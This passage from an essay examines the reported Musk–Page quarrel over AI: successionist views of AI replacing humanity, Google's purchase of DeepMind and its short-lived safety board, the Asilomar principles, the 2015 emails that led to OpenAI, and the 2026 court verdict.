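Tegmark partly agrees with Page on this point. He himself writes that no existing life form could bring the mostly lifeless cosmos to life, and that doing so would take life that can redesign its own hardware. Such life need not all be digital, and it need not get rid of anyone. In Alexander's optimistic story, machines and cyborgs settle the galaxy while humans may stay on Earth.

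Alexander is most confident that humans and AIs will not merge by default. He argues that people have never merged with their swords, cars or laptops, even though surgeons could implant a sword in somebody's arm. He also notes that for about ten years after a computer beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, a grandmaster working with a chess program could beat the program alone, but after that the human added nothing. Chess has one clear goal, however, and people might merge with machines for reasons other than winning. Musk has said he founded Neuralink, his brain-implant company, to help humanity merge with AI.

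Page's fear that alarm about AI would bring in the military, contrary to Google's old slogan "Don't be evil", was reasonable. The argument against delay is less persuasive. If digital life has billions of years to fill the Galaxy, a few decades spent making it safe are a tiny part of the total, while a bad start might be permanent. Delay would matter more to people alive now, who might miss cures for their diseases, but the accounts of the party don't show Page making that argument.

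### Is Page a successionist?

AI successionism is the view that it would be acceptable or good for AI to replace humanity. Sutton defends it publicly. He told Price that there is nothing sacred about humans, and that if people were holding the universe back from being the best it could be, "I think it would be OK" for them to go. He has also written that AI may "displace us from existence" and that people should not resist. Dan Faggella made a more careful case at the New York symposium, which he organized. He suggested that consciousness may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe, and that humanity is a torch that carries the flame. He asked why people should stand in the way if something else could carry it much further, with kinds of bliss and moral value that they can't imagine.

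Anyone who cares about experience wherever it occurs should find some appeal in Faggella's case, which doesn't require contempt for people. But it does require that the AIs that succeed us actually have experiences. Landymore sees another difficulty: successionists treat humans as an expendable stepping stone, yet also give them an important role in the cosmos, and it is unclear where that role could come from.

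Price calls people like Sutton "cheerful apocalyptics" and groups Page with them. As Landymore reports it, Price's evidence is Tegmark's passage about the party, and Landymore himself writes only that Page "may be" another proponent. Samuel goes further and says Page thought people should let digital minds "take over". Tegmark wrote that people should let them be free, which could lead to a takeover but doesn't imply one.

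The philosopher Émile Torres, writing in Truthdig, puts Page among the "pro-extinctionists", people who would welcome, or at least not mourn, humanity's disappearance if intelligent machines took its place. Torres says that Page wants humans to build digital successors "and then step aside". This claim also rests on Tegmark's passage, which contains nothing about stepping aside. Musk's uncorroborated testimony about extinction fits the "pro-extinctionist" label much better.

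Tegmark's label for Page, "digital utopian," fits the evidence best. He also applies it to Sutton and to the roboticist Hans Moravec, who has cheerfully written that humanity is in its last century. Page may have agreed with them about extinction. Or he may have expected people to become part of digital life, as his reported remark about merging suggests, in which case he would not have seen the outcome as extinction.

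Torres would count that as extinction, and argues that thinkers who include "posthuman" descendants in "humanity" are using a definition to hide the end of the species. That warning is fair, but by this broad definition of extinction Musk is a pro-extinctionist too, as Torres says. *The billionaires who think humanity is just a warm-up act* quotes Musk calling humanity a "biological bootloader for digital superintelligence" (a bootloader is the small program that starts up a computer) and predicting that less than one percent of intelligence will eventually be biological. Those are forecasts, and Musk may not like them. Torres thinks the two men differ mainly over what should replace humans. If so, their quarrel in Napa was much narrower than the labels "pro-human" and "speciesist" suggest.

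## What Page did about DeepMind, and whether the quarrel led to OpenAI

Page was running Google when it bought DeepMind, so his dealings with the company help check what other people say he believed. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman had founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build AGI. According to Metz and colleagues, Page wanted to buy the company after he saw its software playing Atari games.

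Musk may have helped bring about the deal. He had invested in DeepMind after Hassabis pointed out that superintelligent machines could follow people to Mars and destroy them there too. He then bragged to Page about the investment, according to *Book review*, a post on the forum LessWrong about Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, *The Infinity Machine* (2026).

### The purchase and its conditions

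By the end of 2012, both Google and Facebook were trying to buy DeepMind. Its founders insisted that nobody use its technology for military purposes and that an independent board of technologists and ethicists oversee its AGI technology. Google offered $650 million and accepted both conditions. Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, offered the founders a bigger payout but would not agree to the conditions.

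This is the clearest known case of Page's company accepting limits on AI, but it did so to get a laboratory he wanted. DeepMind's founders proposed the limits, and Suleyman pushed hardest for the board. The limits were only part of the reason for the sale. Hassabis chose Google mainly because it credibly promised enough computing power, and he had concluded that Zuckerberg couldn't see why AI mattered more than virtual reality or 3D printing. Page may have been glad to accept the military ban, since Tegmark heard him worry at the Napa party that the military would take over AI.

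Musk tried to stop the sale. According to Isaacson, he told Hassabis that "the future of AI should not be controlled by Larry". He also tried to buy DeepMind in early 2014, and Mallaby writes that a year later he was still bitter that the company had turned him down. It isn't clear why DeepMind refused, though Musk might have struggled to raise the money. He profited from his investment when Google bought the company, but he no longer had a stake in it.

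### One meeting at SpaceX

The DeepMind safety board first met on 14 August 2015, more than eighteen months after Google's purchase became public. It met in a conference room just outside Musk's office at SpaceX. Musk and Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, attended.

Hassabis hoped to manage the dangers of AI by getting the best developers onto a single team, which people sometimes compared to the Manhattan Project. Musk and Hoffman listened to DeepMind's plans. Four months later OpenAI launched with support from both, and Hassabis was furious. According to Mallaby, they had come as guests and then "used what they had heard to double-cross him".

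Musk's emails with Sam Altman, who became OpenAI's chief executive, complicate that charge. By the day of the meeting, Musk had already agreed to Altman's plan for a rival laboratory, so he can't have got the idea from DeepMind's presentation. But he was helping to plan a competitor to DeepMind while sitting on a board meant to oversee it, which is a serious conflict of interest whatever he did with the information.

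The board does not appear to have met again. Musk's conflict explains why its original membership couldn't last, but not why Google failed to find new members. Page, who ran the company and was at the meeting, must share the responsibility for that failure.

### The plan for a separate DeepMind

Mallaby describes a later, more ambitious arrangement in which DeepMind would have become a semi-independent company with nine directors, three each from DeepMind, Alphabet and outside. If those directors decided by simple majority, Alphabet, though it owned DeepMind, would have needed at least two votes besides its own to get its way.

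According to Mallaby, Page supported the plan. But he deferred to Sundar Pichai, who had succeeded him as Google's chief executive in 2015, and he arrived late at a decisive meeting. The plan failed, and DeepMind is still part of Google.

Hassabis and Pichai were on bad terms around 2017. Mallaby's reviewer thought Pichai was a little shortsighted about AI then. In the reviewer's view, Google's founders had understood AI's future better but weren't active enough in the company to compensate. Page was Pichai's boss and could have overruled him.

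Perhaps Page wanted the plan less than DeepMind's founders did. He may also have lost interest in running things, which would fit with his withdrawal from public life. And he had just handed the company to someone else, which is an ordinary reason not to overrule his successor about one of its most expensive divisions.

Even Page's support for the plan doesn't clearly show that he was concerned about safety. The plan would have given outsiders real power over DeepMind, but it would also have freed the researchers from Google's commercial managers, and someone impatient for digital life could have supported it for that reason alone.

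### Page at Asilomar

In January 2017 Page attended a conference on beneficial AI at Asilomar, California, where Tegmark's Future of Life Institute was gathering support for a set of principles. According to the institute, the organizers surveyed everyone present and kept 23 principles, each supported by at least 90 percent of participants. Page could have been in the minority on any of them or skipped the survey, so the results don't show how he answered.

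Page's signature would be revealing, because parts of the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) are hard to reconcile with the views Tegmark attributes to him. The tenth principle calls for the goals and behavior of highly autonomous systems to align with human values. Under the sixteenth, humans choose "how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems". The last allows superintelligence to be developed only for "the benefit of all humanity". Someone who wanted digital minds to be free would have trouble accepting at least the sixteenth, unless he expected humans to choose to free them.

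There is no good evidence that Page signed. When California's legislature endorsed the principles in August 2018, the Future of Life Institute (2018) began its list of signatories with Hassabis, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, Musk, Ray Kurzweil and Stephen Hawking. An institute wanting to show its support would probably have put a founder of Google near the top too, so Page probably did not sign. But thousands of people did, and heads of large companies often have legal reasons not to sign such documents even when they agree with them.

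Page agreed to oversight when DeepMind's founders asked for it, but seems to have done little to make it work. His agreement counts somewhat against Musk's claim that Page didn't care about safety, because an indifferent buyer could have refused the conditions, as Zuckerberg did (though Page might then have lost the deal). Page's behavior fits better with Tegmark's description of him as almost certain that things would turn out well. Someone that confident could reasonably agree to an oversight board without feeling any urgency to organize it.

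### Musk's claim about OpenAI

Musk testified that OpenAI exists because of Page's insult. According to live notes by Robertson (2026), he also told the jury that it exists because of his conversations with Page, who he thought did not care enough about the danger. Years of conversations could well lead a rich and worried man to fund a laboratory. A single insult is a much less likely cause, so that is the claim that needs testing.

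The order of events in 2015 seems at first to support the idea that the quarrel led to OpenAI. The party was in July, and a few weeks later Musk had dinner at the Rosewood hotel in Silicon Valley with several researchers and Altman, who then ran the startup incubator Y Combinator. OpenAI launched in December, and Metz and colleagues write that the dinner led to its creation.

Musk has also consistently given Page as the reason since April 2023, more than seven years after the events. He had started xAI, his own competitor to OpenAI, the month before, according to a timeline that OpenAI (2024) published. By then he had a reason to present OpenAI as a noble project that other people had spoiled. He may still be telling the truth, but his consistency would be stronger evidence if it went back to 2015.

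### The emails of May and June 2015

The emails that came out in the lawsuit, collected in *OpenAI email archives from Musk v Altman*, are better evidence than anyone's memory. On 25 May 2015, nearly eight weeks before the date Tegmark gives for the party, Altman wrote to Musk that he had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. He thought the answer was almost definitely no, and that in that case it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first".

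Altman suggested that Y Combinator start a "Manhattan Project for AI" and thought he could recruit many of the top 50 or so people in the field. A nonprofit would hold the technology for the world, and the researchers would get "startup-like compensation" if the project worked. Musk answered two hours later that it was "probably worth a conversation".

On 24 June Altman sent a fuller plan. The laboratory would try to create the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment", with safety as "a first-class requirement". It would start with seven to ten people in a spare building in Mountain View. Five people would govern it: Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Altman. They would decide how to use the technology for the good of the world when that wasn't obvious. Altman also hoped Musk would come by once a month or so to talk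 to the researchers, or at least support the project in public, which would help with recruiting.

Musk's full reply, sent the same day, was "Agree on all." It also appears in *Evidence exhibits Elon Musk Sam Altman OpenAI trial* (2026).

Musk had therefore agreed to help govern a rival to Google more than three weeks before 18 July. If Page first called him a speciesist at the party, the insult can't be why OpenAI exists. OpenAI was Altman's idea, and neither of his proposals mentions Page. The plan was already under way by the time of the dinner at the Rosewood, which moved it forward.

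The quarrel could still have affected how hard Musk worked on OpenAI. Agreeing by email in June took little effort, but by the end of the year he had recruited Ilya Sutskever from Google, and in November he told his partners that $100 million was too little and that they should aim for $1 billion. He went on to contribute $38 million, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). He may have been reacting to the quarrel or simply doing what he had agreed to do in June, and the dates fit either explanation.

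### Other reasons for a rival to Google

Musk has given several other reasons. In his November 2023 podcast interview, Mollman reports, he said that Google had acquired DeepMind, had "probably two-thirds of all the AI researchers in the world" and had "basically infinite money and compute". He added only afterwards that the man in charge did not care about safety. Anyone afraid of one company controlling AI would have worried about Google even under a more cautious founder. Metz and colleagues cite both Musk's conviction that Page was wrong and his anger at losing DeepMind as motives.

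Musk feared both DeepMind and Demis Hassabis, who ran it. In a February 2016 email, which OpenAI has published, Musk guessed that the chance of DeepMind "creating a deep mind" would probably pass 10 percent within two or three years. In 2017, OpenAI co-founders Sutskever and Greg Brockman wrote to Musk, "You are concerned that Demis could create an AGI dictatorship." Musk denounced Hassabis as an evil genius, citing his past work on a computer game called *Evil Genius*, even though Hassabis had himself warned Musk about superintelligence and is not known to have called anyone a speciesist.

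One commenter on the email archive suspects that Musk would have found some other fault with Google if Page had been more careful, because people like Musk and Altman want to do the most important thing there is and believe they can do it better than anyone else. This is a guess about character, but later events give it some support. OpenAI says that in 2017 Musk demanded a majority of the shares, absolute control and the post of chief executive in a planned for-profit company, and that he left in February 2018 after his partners refused. However, OpenAI published this account while defending itself against his lawsuit, and in June 2015 Musk had been willing to share control with four other people.

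Musk's version also tends to obscure the role of Altman, who proposed the laboratory, suggested the nonprofit, offered the building and put himself on the board. His partners Brockman and Sutskever were unsure what drove him. In 2017 they asked him, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" and how it connected to his political goals. Whether Altman feared Google, wanted power or thought that AI was coming anyway, his reasons did not depend on what Page had said to Musk.

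But Altman needed Musk, whom he has called "a talent magnet and attention magnet". Without Musk's money and recruiting, OpenAI might have been smaller or might not have existed. If years of arguing with Page made Musk more willing to accept Altman's proposal, then Page had some part in OpenAI's existence. This more modest claim is quite plausible, and it would be so even if Page had never used the word "speciesist".

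### If the party was in 2013

If Isaacson's date for the party is right, it would support Musk's stronger claim. The insult would have come about two years before Altman's first email, and Musk's willingness to join Altman might look like a result of it. In Isaacson's account, Musk's attempt to stop the DeepMind sale also appears to be a result of the insult.

Even if the quarrel took place in 2013, the long gap before OpenAI would need explaining. On that timeline, Musk first responded by trying to buy an existing laboratory, and he agreed to a new one only when somebody else suggested it. The 2013 date is also poorly supported. If the quarrel took place in 2015, the insult could have prompted OpenAI only if Page called Musk a "speciesist" before Musk agreed to Altman's plan in June. Page may have done so in private earlier that year, but there is no evidence that he did.

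### The verdict, and what Musk says now

The 2026 trial did not settle any of this. According to Roytburg, OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, told the jurors that Musk had lost a power struggle and was suing out of "sour grapes". Even if Savitt is right about why Musk left and later sued, that doesn't explain why he joined.

On 18 May the nine-member advisory jury took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late, Michigan Public (2026) reported. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed and dismissed his claims. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that the limit was three years and that the jury did not rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed its nonprofit purpose. The jury answered only questions about timing on the verdict form reproduced in The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026). The court therefore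 made no finding on Musk's story about Page.

Musk announced that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. As of late July, he still intended to appeal, according to The News International's *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI* (2026). No appeal ruling is known.

That month he told *The Economist* that he had created OpenAI as a counterweight to Google because Google had "more or less a monopoly on AI". He did not mention Page in that answer, which *Elon Musk on AI* (2026) transcribes. He then said that creating OpenAI, and the departure of the people who later founded its competitor Anthropic, had sped up AI, "which wasn't really my intention".

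He is probably right about the effect. AI companies had been fairly cautious about releasing new models until OpenAI put out ChatGPT in 2022, and five months later Hassabis told Mallaby, "This is wartime." Mallaby leans toward thinking a race was inevitable anyway, but his reviewer isn't convinced.

In the same interview, Musk said he had decided to look on the bright side. He still saw some risk, but he sometimes thought that even if there were a button to stop AI, "we probably shouldn't press it", because the most likely outcome was abundance for everyone. Page had made a similar prediction in 2014.
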